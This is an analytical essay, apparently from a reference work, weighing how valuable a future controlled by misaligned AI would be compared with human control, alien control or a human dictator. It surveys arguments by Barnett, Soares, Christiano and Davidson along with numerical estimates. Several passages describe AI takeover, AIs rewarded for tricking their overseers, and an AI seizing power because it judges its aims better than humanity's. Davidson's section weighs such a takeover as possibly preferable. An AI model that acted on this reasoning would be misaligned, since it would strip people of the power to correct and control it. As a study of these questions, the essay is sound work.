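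Some readers object that a successor chosen for its niceness isn't unaligned. This is partly a dispute about what "unaligned" means, since the simulated people aren't trying to do what their makers want, even if we admire them. His example shows that an AI doesn't have to be obedient to be a good successor. But it gives little reason to expect current training methods to produce one, because the simulated people got their values from evolution and from living together.

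According to *Philosophical Cyborg*, Christiano still prefers aligned AI and treats a good successor as a backup plan. People who control their AIs can spend centuries thinking and then hand over the future if they decide they should, but they probably couldn't take it back from a successor they regretted. Barnett replies that waiting isn't neutral, since everyone alive today would die in the meantime and leave the decision to a new generation with values of its own. He thinks waiting seems to keep our options open only if we already trust human values more than others.

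People might also build AIs to pursue whatever is truly good, and then dislike the result. Forethought replies that handing over the future only has to be better than the alternative, which is also likely to be far from ideal and to involve large changes in human values. It also suggests that people could strike a deal in which current values govern the space around us and AIs create as much value as possible further away. These are good reasons not to reject a future merely because it is strange, but they apply only if the AIs really are pursuing the good, and an automated company like PepsiCo would not be.

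### Does an impartial observer have a reason to prefer human aims?

Barnett argued in 2024 that utilitarians have no clear reason to prefer a future with aligned AI. His argument has five main premises.

1. Impartial utilitarians count the welfare or preferences of every moral patient, whatever it happens to want.
2. Unaligned AIs would probably be moral patients.
3. Aligned AIs are no more likely to be conscious, since developers would train both kinds in similar ways and choose designs mainly for efficiency.
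4. Humans are unlikely to use aligned AI to fill the universe with happy beings, because few humans are utilitarians.
5. Unaligned AIs might care about creating good experiences at least as much as humans do.

He concludes that work on alignment may be roughly neutral from a utilitarian point of view, though he considers this very uncertain. He also thinks alignment is clearly valuable for people alive today, who don't want to die.

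In support of the second premise, Barnett points out that octopuses are widely thought to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If that worm wasn't conscious, consciousness evolved at least twice, in very different brains. Leading theories of consciousness also don't seem to require biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once. A computer might do the same. Barnett therefore expects consciousness to arise in most sophisticated minds, especially if AIs learn to act in complex physical environments as animals did.

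AI systems might not need the kind of experience that evolution gave animals, though. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pain helps it do both. In a neural network, gradient descent does the learning separately, and the network need not receive its score. It isn't obvious that anything in this process plays the role of pain or pleasure. We can't settle this by asking the models, because they learned how people talk about feelings and developers can train them to claim or deny having any.

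Even if the first powerful AIs were conscious, their successors might not be. An AI that placed no value on its own experience could redesign itself to save energy by removing its consciousness. Human descendants might also stop being conscious by accident, for instance if uploading copied their behaviour but not their feelings. Most of them, though, would at least be trying to stay conscious. This is one reason to doubt the third premise over the long run, even if both kinds of AI start out alike.

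The fourth premise is easier to defend. Barnett cites population as well as people's reluctance to interfere with wild habitats. Total utilitarianism favours a vast population as long as the extra lives are worth living, but birth rates are falling in much of the world, and he knows of no government that has considered the radical measures this theory might recommend. People who controlled aligned AI might remain few and become extremely rich, whereas unaligned AIs might be far more numerous and poorer, which a total utilitarian could prefer.

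For the fifth premise, Barnett compares utilitarianism to building pyramids. Humans aren't very interested in pyramids, and a pyramid is a simple shape that many civilisations might think of, so he sees no reason to expect aliens to build fewer than we do. Creating good experiences is also a simple idea, and AIs would learn about it from human writing. His critics reply that humans become utilitarians because they feel pleasure and pain themselves and sympathise with others who do, not just because the idea is simple. An AI that lacked either the feelings or the sympathy would be less likely to care about creating good experiences, however well it understood the idea.

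### Does value have to be deliberate?

The main objection to Barnett's argument is that nearly all value would come from agents who deliberately created good lives, and very little from beings who happened to feel something while they worked or consumed. A computer the size of a moon could produce far more happiness if someone designed it for that purpose than if it ran factories whose workers were sometimes content. Christiano has similarly argued that if we wouldn't be glad for an AI to get what it wants, we shouldn't count on much value as a side effect, because nobody would be trying to produce it.

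The strength of this objection depends on two quantities. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources, and each unit it spends on ordinary purposes produces one unit of welfare. The table uses invented figures to show its total welfare if it also spends some resources on deliberately creating good lives.

| Share spent on creating good lives | Total if this is twice as productive | Total if this is 1,000 times as productive |
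|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100.1 | 199.9 |
| 1% | 101 | 1,099 |
| 2% | 102 | 2,098 |

If deliberate creation is 1,000 times as productive, a human civilisation that devotes 1% of its resources to it is eleven times as good as an AI civilisation that devotes nothing. If it is only twice as productive, the two are almost equally good. In the 1,000-times case, an AI civilisation that devoted 2% could be nearly twice as good as the human one, so the objection holds only if there is also reason to think that humans would devote more to deliberate creation than AIs would.

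Barnett challenges both parts of the objection. He sees no reason why altruism should produce more intense happiness than selfishness. An AI that used a moon-sized computer to give itself the best possible experience would create as much welfare as one that did the same for somebody else. He also asks why humans would be more likely than unaligned AIs to use resources to create good lives.

His critics answer that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings like themselves. Ten billion selfish people could become extremely rich, but there would still be only ten billion of them, and they would probably use a galaxy's resources very inefficiently to produce happiness. The same is true of selfish AIs. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the altruists in each civilisation, even if they are a tiny minority.

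The critics also expect that thoughtful humans, after reflection, would agree with each other more than with AIs. Disagreement could lead to a large loss of value even among agents who all want to create good experiences. One critic suggests that, for the same computing power, one agent's favourite experiences could easily be worth a hundred times less by another agent's standards.

This is a reasonable argument for preferring human descendants, but it rests partly on guesses about what people would conclude after reflection. We know that some humans spend their own money on strangers and animals, and we have no comparable evidence about AIs with their own resources. Barnett is right that this is a weak basis for a confident judgement. That basis would disappear if human altruists lost their influence or changed their minds.

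### Would an AI welcome strange minds?

Soares argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that impartial concern for all minds is itself a value that an AI might not have. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand, but he doesn't expect current methods to produce one.

He compares two kinds of human desire. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, and doesn't mind whether an AI agrees. He also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and aliens to have whatever they enjoy. The second desire includes more beings, but it is still one that humans happen to have, and its generosity alone won't lead an AI to acquire it.

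In one of his parables, human explorers meet the servants of an alien ant queen. The servants say the queen would love to kill the humans and lay her eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so she would like to trade. The humans ask whether she is sentient, and she is. They had assumed that every sentient being would respect all the others, but the servants see this as a human peculiarity. So even if Barnett is right that AIs will be conscious, they may not care whether anyone else is conscious.

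*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses a different parable, about aliens who care deeply about the number of stones in a home. Some numbers seem right to them and others wrong. A human visitor could learn to predict which homes the aliens would admire, but she would not want to bring stones into her own living room. Becoming more intelligent would only improve her predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could come to understand our love of friendship or fun in the same way, without sharing it.

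The parable is a good reply to the idea that intelligence alone leads to kindness, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. The visitor grew up without stones and had no reason to adopt the aliens' taste, whereas AIs learn from human writing and developers reward them for considerate behaviour. These differences don't guarantee that an AI will care about us.

The parable is about whether strange beings would care about our happiness, but Hanson's suggestion that joy may be common among minds is about whether they would be happy themselves. The aliens in the parable might be delighted whenever they got the number of stones right. If most minds feel something like joy when they succeed, a civilisation of AIs could be very bad for humans and still contain a great deal of happiness.

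Hanson may be right, but the evidence is thin. Evolution seems to have produced feelings more than once, in humans and in octopuses, but this is weak evidence about minds that developers make in another way. Joy would also have to survive billions of years of redesign by AIs that might not value it. Even if it did, someone who wants more from the future than pleasant feelings might see little value in galaxies full of beings that enjoy counting stones.

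An AI might also care about others only slightly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes an unresolved debate between Soares and Christiano. Christiano thinks AIs could plausibly be at least somewhat kind to us, much as humans are somewhat kind to animals. A little kindness might be enough for an AI to leave humans a planet, since one planet is a tiny part of what it could own, but that wouldn't make the other galaxies valuable. The comparison with animals also gives some reason for worry, because humans run factory farms as well as setting aside nature reserves.

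### Could the future be worse than an empty one?

A civilisation with nothing good in it could be worse than no civilisation at all, because it could contain suffering. Evolution seems to have given animals pain because it helps them avoid harm, which suggests that pain can be an efficient way to control behaviour. A superintelligence might therefore build workers that suffer if they needed fewer resources or were more reliable than workers that don't. Humans evolved to sympathise with each other partly because they had to live together. An AI with no rivals and no need for friends might lack this sympathy, so it could create vast numbers of suffering workers without any wish to hurt them.

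An AI civilisation might not need suffering. A clever worker can understand that something will damage it without feeling pain, and people who are trying hard to achieve a goal rarely hurt themselves for motivation. Fear and stress might be more useful than pain to an intelligent mind, though. How much suffering an AI civilisation would contain also depends on how simple a system can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a complex sense of self, few programs might suffer, but if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI could run enormous numbers of them without noticing their suffering.

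For this reason, ensuring that AIs are conscious isn't enough. *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* says that relying on conscious AI without solving alignment is a gamble, because suffering could spread in as many ways as happiness. An unconscious paperclip maximiser would at least produce no suffering. Someone who gives much more weight to suffering than to happiness might prefer it to a civilisation of conscious AIs whose lives were mostly good.

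A small amount of kindness could matter most in preventing suffering. Suppose an AI needs a trillion workers, and workers that don't suffer take 1% more resources to run than workers that do. An indifferent AI would choose the ones that suffer. An AI willing to use 1% more resources to avoid suffering would prevent all of it, even if it never created a happy being for its own sake. If the painless workers took 50% more resources, such a slight concern wouldn't be enough.

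People often behave like the slightly kind AI. Many shoppers disapprove of factory farming but still buy the cheaper chicken, and people kill tens of billions of farm animals for food every year. If human descendants took such habits into space, they might run digital workers whose suffering they didn't recognise. Even perfect alignment might not prevent this, because an AI whose makers told it to care only about humans could be as indifferent to every other mind as a paperclip maximiser.

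Human descendants would have the advantage of knowing from experience what suffering is, and some would campaign to reduce it, as people already do on behalf of farm animals. But they might also be cruel in ways that an indifferent AI would not, since a paperclip maximiser has no interest in revenge or punishment.

Finally, an AI civilisation could be worse than no civilisation at all, even if it contained no suffering. If intelligent life would otherwise arise elsewhere, or is already on its way to the same stars, an expanding paperclip maximiser would take resources that those beings could have used. A nuclear war that wiped out humanity would leave those resources for them.

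## How much worse, if at all, do people expect an AI-controlled future to be?

People who try to improve the long-run future often treat one controlled by AI as worth about nothing. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach that aims to avoid outcomes of roughly zero value, such as human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. A few people have given other figures. All of the figures are personal judgements, because nobody has observed a future civilisation run by AI or by human descendants.

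In 2024, Neyman wrote in *Eric Neyman's Shortform* that people who work on AI alignment, himself included, had generally not thought enough about whether, by their own values, aligned AI would lead to a better world than unaligned AI. He asked whether the value of a misaligned AI's world "rounds to zero" or is still substantial.

### Would aliens do better than AIs?

A participant in a 2023 online debate said they would be reasonably happy to turn the universe over to aliens, and guessed that this would achieve 50–90% of the value of human control. They expected AIs that took over to achieve 10–30%. They said they had spent about a day thinking about the question, and that people whose views they might defer to had probably spent less than three years on it in total.

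Their opponent, who was less worried about AI, found this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from human writing and developers try to give them good values, while neither is true of aliens. The opponent thought preferring aliens to AIs was a bit like preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants.

The more worried participant replied that the 10–30% applied only to AIs that had taken over. If an AI seizes power, its makers have probably failed to give it the values they wanted. Such an AI might have read the equivalent of 100 million years of low-quality web text and then been trained with rewards for results, including results it got by tricking its overseers. The participant also felt that aliens are in roughly our position, so we should be willing to swap places with them. This is close to the golden rule behind Christiano's test for a good successor.

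The opponent answered that evolution and culture reward deception too, so people may lie about what they would do as dictator of the world. This is a fair reply to the worry about deception, but a takeover would still be evidence about an AI's values.

Soares also preferred aliens in estimates he gave in 2022. He expects evolved species to share more with us than AIs would, because natural selection rewarded their ancestors, like ours, for having descendants, while developers reward AIs for being good at tasks. He thinks most alien civilisations would seem pretty good or mediocre to us. He gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, if his understanding of consciousness is roughly right. He is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of randomly produced superintelligent AIs would be conscious.

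Soares concedes that having more in common with us could make some aliens worse than AIs. A species that cares about conscious experience can set out to create misery as well as joy. He still thinks the similarity helps on average, but humans are the only technological species he can generalise from.

The comparison depends on whether a shared kind of origin matters more than direct exposure to human culture. For AIs that resemble current language models, exposure seems to matter at least as much. Soares's argument is stronger for AIs trained mostly by rewarding success.

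### Soares's odds

Soares sorted possible futures into classes, from "strong utopia", which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, to outcomes about as bad as physically possible. He considered strong utopia practically certain if people managed to make superintelligent AI pursue exactly what they would ideally want. If they built a misaligned superintelligence instead, he gave a 90% chance of a universe with little or no conscious experience and a 10% chance of something positive.

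These two cases are extremes. Developers mostly train AIs to do what customers ask, so an AI under human control might be neither perfectly aimed at the good nor misaligned. The gap between Soares's figures is therefore larger than the gap between an AI takeover and ordinary human control.

He also considered a humanity that never builds superintelligence. The percentages here come from his odds.

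| Outcome | No superintelligence | No superintelligence and no hostile aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 3% | 14% |
| Weak utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Lives about as good as a fairly happy person's today | 21% | 3% |
| Mediocre, with much conscious experience | 15% | 7% |
| Mediocre, with little or none | 42% | 7% |
| Worse than an empty universe | 3% | 1% |

The chance of some kind of utopia is 18% in the first column and 82% in the second. The first figure is lower because Soares thinks that without superintelligence, humanity would have an 80% chance of eventually losing its part of the universe to aliens or to an AI that aliens had built. His view of human values is the same in both columns. He describes all these numbers as rough and unstable, and says he might revise them after a few more minutes' thought.

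### Agreement on the number, disagreement on what it means

The less worried participant in the 2023 debate eventually gave figures too, while saying that they hadn't thought about them much.

| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

Their estimate of 15% for unaligned AI falls within their opponent's range of 10–30%. The two had argued at length before discovering that they might disagree only slightly, because one had stressed how much value would be lost and the other how much would be left. A future with 15% of the value of a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies would lack most of that value, but it could still contain far more good than all of human history so far.

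The figures also depend on what the participant cares about. They said they cared less about humanity as a species than about sentient beings having good experiences and about the people alive now, with their communities, relationships and present values. Much of this will be gone in a century whatever happens with AI. The participant therefore values unaligned AI at 15% of aligned AI if both arrive tomorrow, but at 50% if both arrive in a hundred years.

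Such a view counts heavily against waiting. On these figures, building AI tomorrow with a 41% chance of aligning it is as good as waiting a century for certain success, because 0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15 is about 50. Someone who cared only about the distant future would accept a much longer delay to improve the odds.

Someone who replied to Neyman compared other futures with one in which they controlled the universe themselves. They guessed that control by humanity in general would lose about a third of the value, and seem to have meant that AI control would keep only about a ninth. If so, the AI future would be worth about a sixth as much as the human one, again between 10% and 30%.

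This writer expected people to spend more than half of all intergalactic resources on aims chosen after careful and fairly altruistic reflection. People who never reflected this way probably wouldn't want distant galaxies. Forethought is more doubtful about where reflection leads, so someone who shared its doubts would give human control a lower figure and see a smaller gap between human and AI control.

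The estimate of a ninth leaves out trade, but the same writer thought perhaps half the value of AI control would come from "acausal trade". Here, two civilisations that can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each predicts the other will do the same. An AI with no interest in human values might produce some of what we value as its side of such a deal. Nobody knows whether such deals would happen, and the writer was "incredibly unconfident" in their numbers.

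The writer also thought AI control would be considerably better than nobody ever using the stars, but somewhat worse than leaving them alone, because aliens might make better use of them. At the midpoints of the ranges from the 2023 debate, AI control is worth 20% and alien control 70%. AI control is then worse than leaving the stars alone if there is more than a 29% chance (20/70) that aliens would otherwise use them.

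Another participant in Neyman's discussion guessed that a universe controlled by misaligned AI would have negative expected value, partly because they gave extra weight to suffering and partly because they expected such an AI to have a bad influence on other civilisations.

### Two other standards

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AIs took over, about half of the people alive now would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Extinction accounts for half of those expected deaths, so about a third of people would die, on average, in takeovers that humanity survived.

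Some people might survive because the AIs cared about them slightly, or because aliens rewarded the AIs for sparing them. As with Christiano's slightly kind AI, their survival would not make the rest of the universe valuable.

Barnett's utilitarian argument in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* implies that, judged impartially, an AI-controlled future would be about as good as a human-controlled one. Greenblatt thinks it makes sense even for a utilitarian who cares about the enormous scale of the future to prevent unaligned AIs from controlling resources.

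### Would a human dictator be worse?

Most of these estimates compare AI control with human control in general. But AI could also help one person or a small group take over the world. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking this would be worse than an AI takeover, but he gives no numbers.

He first compares how humans and AIs behave before anyone takes over. People fall well short of their own moral standards, while current models are mostly patient, honest and kind. He thinks this follows from how each was made. Evolution favoured ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still benefit from subtler kinds of selfishness. Developers can choose an AI's training data, watch nearly everything it does in training and reward only good behaviour. They can also monitor much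 of its thinking, which nobody can do with a person.

But Davidson accepts that an AI that seizes power probably has worse values than most AIs, and that this matters more for AIs than for people because we know less about what AIs will want. Human values vary within a range we know fairly well. AI values might be better on average but vary much more, so the worst AIs could be far worse than the worst people.

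He then argues that whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects law and other people's freedom, and less on what it would do with the universe. An AI might care about human welfare and take over because it thinks it could promote it better than we can. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI accept control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

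The humans most likely to attempt a takeover tend to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some are also sadistic or vengeful, which could make their rule worse than an empty universe. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have these traits. On the other hand, dictators often do terrible things to keep power, and a ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to do them.

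Davidson also expects an AI that could take over to be too intelligent to make catastrophic mistakes, such as mishandling threats. This is a smaller advantage over a human ruler than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, the human could take advice from AIs.

### Replies to Davidson

Davidson raises one of the best objections to his own view, which is that a growing share of AI training uses automated tasks. These tasks reward drives such as making progress every minute and avoiding anything unnecessary, and an AI with such drives might produce little that anyone would value. He still expects it to retain some concern for people and create a lot of value.

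Current models also give up little by behaving well, since a chatbot has no use for the imaginary money it gives away in an experiment. People, too, describe themselves as kinder than they turn out to be when something is at stake. Davidson hopes that developers can use each generation of trusted AIs to monitor the next, but nobody has shown that this would catch selfishness in a system much cleverer than its overseers.

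Another reply is that humanity may be more likely to survive a terrible human ruler than an AI takeover. Even a terrible ruler usually wants something from other people, such as love, admiration or fear, and so has a reason to keep some of them alive, whereas an AI that took over might have no reason to spare anyone. As long as humans survive, their society might recover.

But past conquerors needed soldiers, workers and courtiers, and none could have replaced them all. A ruler with advanced AI could make companions who were funnier, more attractive and more obedient than people. Most rulers might still want human subjects, but we can't tell from history, because no ruler has ever had the choice. Survival is still an advantage of human takeover, but a less certain one than it first appears.

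### How assuming a takeover can reverse the ranking

An example with invented numbers shows why the condition matters so much. In it, each future is worth between 0 and 1, and each possible ruler has either good or bad values.

| | AI | Human ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Good values: probability and worth | 70%, 0.8 | 50%, 0.6 |
| Bad values: probability and worth | 30%, 0.05 | 50%, 0.2 |
| Chance of takeover with good values | 2% | 1% |
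| Chance of takeover with bad values | 30% | 5% |
| Expected value before assuming a takeover | 0.575 | 0.40 |
| Expected value after assuming a takeover | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Out of 1,000 such AIs, 700 have good values and 14 of those take over. The other 300 have bad values and 90 of those take over. AIs with good values therefore make up only 13% of the 104 takeovers, and the expected value of an AI takeover is (14 × 0.8 + 90 × 0.05)/104, or about 0.15. Out of 1,000 potential human rulers, 5 with good values and 25 with bad values take over, so the expected value of a human takeover is (5 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.2)/30, or about 0.27.

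The AI is better than the human on average, but an AI that takes over is worse than a human who does. Counting only those who take over lowers both averages, and it lowers the AI's more. This is because bad AIs are 15 times as likely as good ones to take over, while bad humans are five times as likely as good ones, and because a future run by a bad AI is worth much less than one run by a bad human.

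Davidson disputes both assumptions, and changing either one reverses the ranking again. So does allowing for a cruel dictator.

| Change to the example | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Bad AIs take over 6% of the time, not 30% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| A bad AI's future is worth 0.3, not 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| A bad human's future is worth −0.2, not 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.07 |

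The second row represents Davidson's claim that whether an AI takes over depends more on whether it rejects control than on whether its aims are bad. Evidence about how often AIs with good aims would seize power could therefore change the answer as much as evidence about their aims. But only AIs that seem well behaved are likely to reach the public, so researchers have few chances to study the ones that matter most.

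How bad an AI takeover would be also depends on how alignment fails. One of Davidson's readers pointed out that people who work on alignment are most likely to make a difference in cases where alignment only just fails or only just succeeds. An AI that developers had nearly aligned would probably keep some human values, so its takeover might be much better than the average one. Close cases therefore matter more to someone deciding whether to work on alignment than to someone forecasting what will happen.

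### Where the disagreement comes from

Set side by side, the estimates turn out to answer rather different questions.

| Estimate | Standard of value | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | Broad human values on reflection | Misaligned superintelligence | 10% chance of something positive |
| More worried debater, 2023 | Their own values | AI takeover | 10–30% of human control |
| Less worried debater, 2023 | Mainly present people and their values, plus good experiences | Unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% of aligned AI |
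| Reply to Neyman, 2024 | The writer's values on reflection, without trade | AI takeover | About 11% of the writer's own control |
| Another reply, 2024 | Extra weight on suffering | Misaligned AI controls the universe | Below zero |
| *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, 2024 | Utilitarian | Unaligned AI, with or without a takeover | Roughly equal to aligned AI |
| Davidson, 2025 | Human moral standards | AI takeover | Perhaps better than a human takeover |
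| Redwood Research | Survival of people alive now | AI takeover | About half die |

Several of these claims could be true together. A takeover could kill half of humanity, produce 15% of the value of human control and still be better than rule by a sadist. The 15% could also be the average of a few excellent futures and many worthless ones, rather than the value of a typical AI future.

Estimates differ most because they use different standards of value. On the same facts, changing the standard can move the value of an AI-controlled future from below zero to equal to that of a human-controlled one. The second-largest source of difference is the condition each estimate assumes. In the invented example, assuming a takeover reduces the value of the AI future by almost three-quarters.

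The comparison also depends on the human baseline, which people rarely specify. Suppose an AI takeover is worth 0.15, as in the example. At least three alternatives could reasonably count as human control. The AI future is a quarter as good as a free society worth 0.6, and more than half as good as rule by the human ruler, worth 0.27. It is better than a future left to human descendants if their values drift until that future is worth only 0.1.

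Anyone deciding how hard to work on preventing an AI takeover needs an average over all these alternatives, weighted by likelihood. Raising the estimate for an AI takeover from 0 to 0.15 reduces the benefit of getting the free society instead by a quarter, from 0.6 to 0.45. Replacing the free society with the single ruler reduces it much further, to about 0.12.
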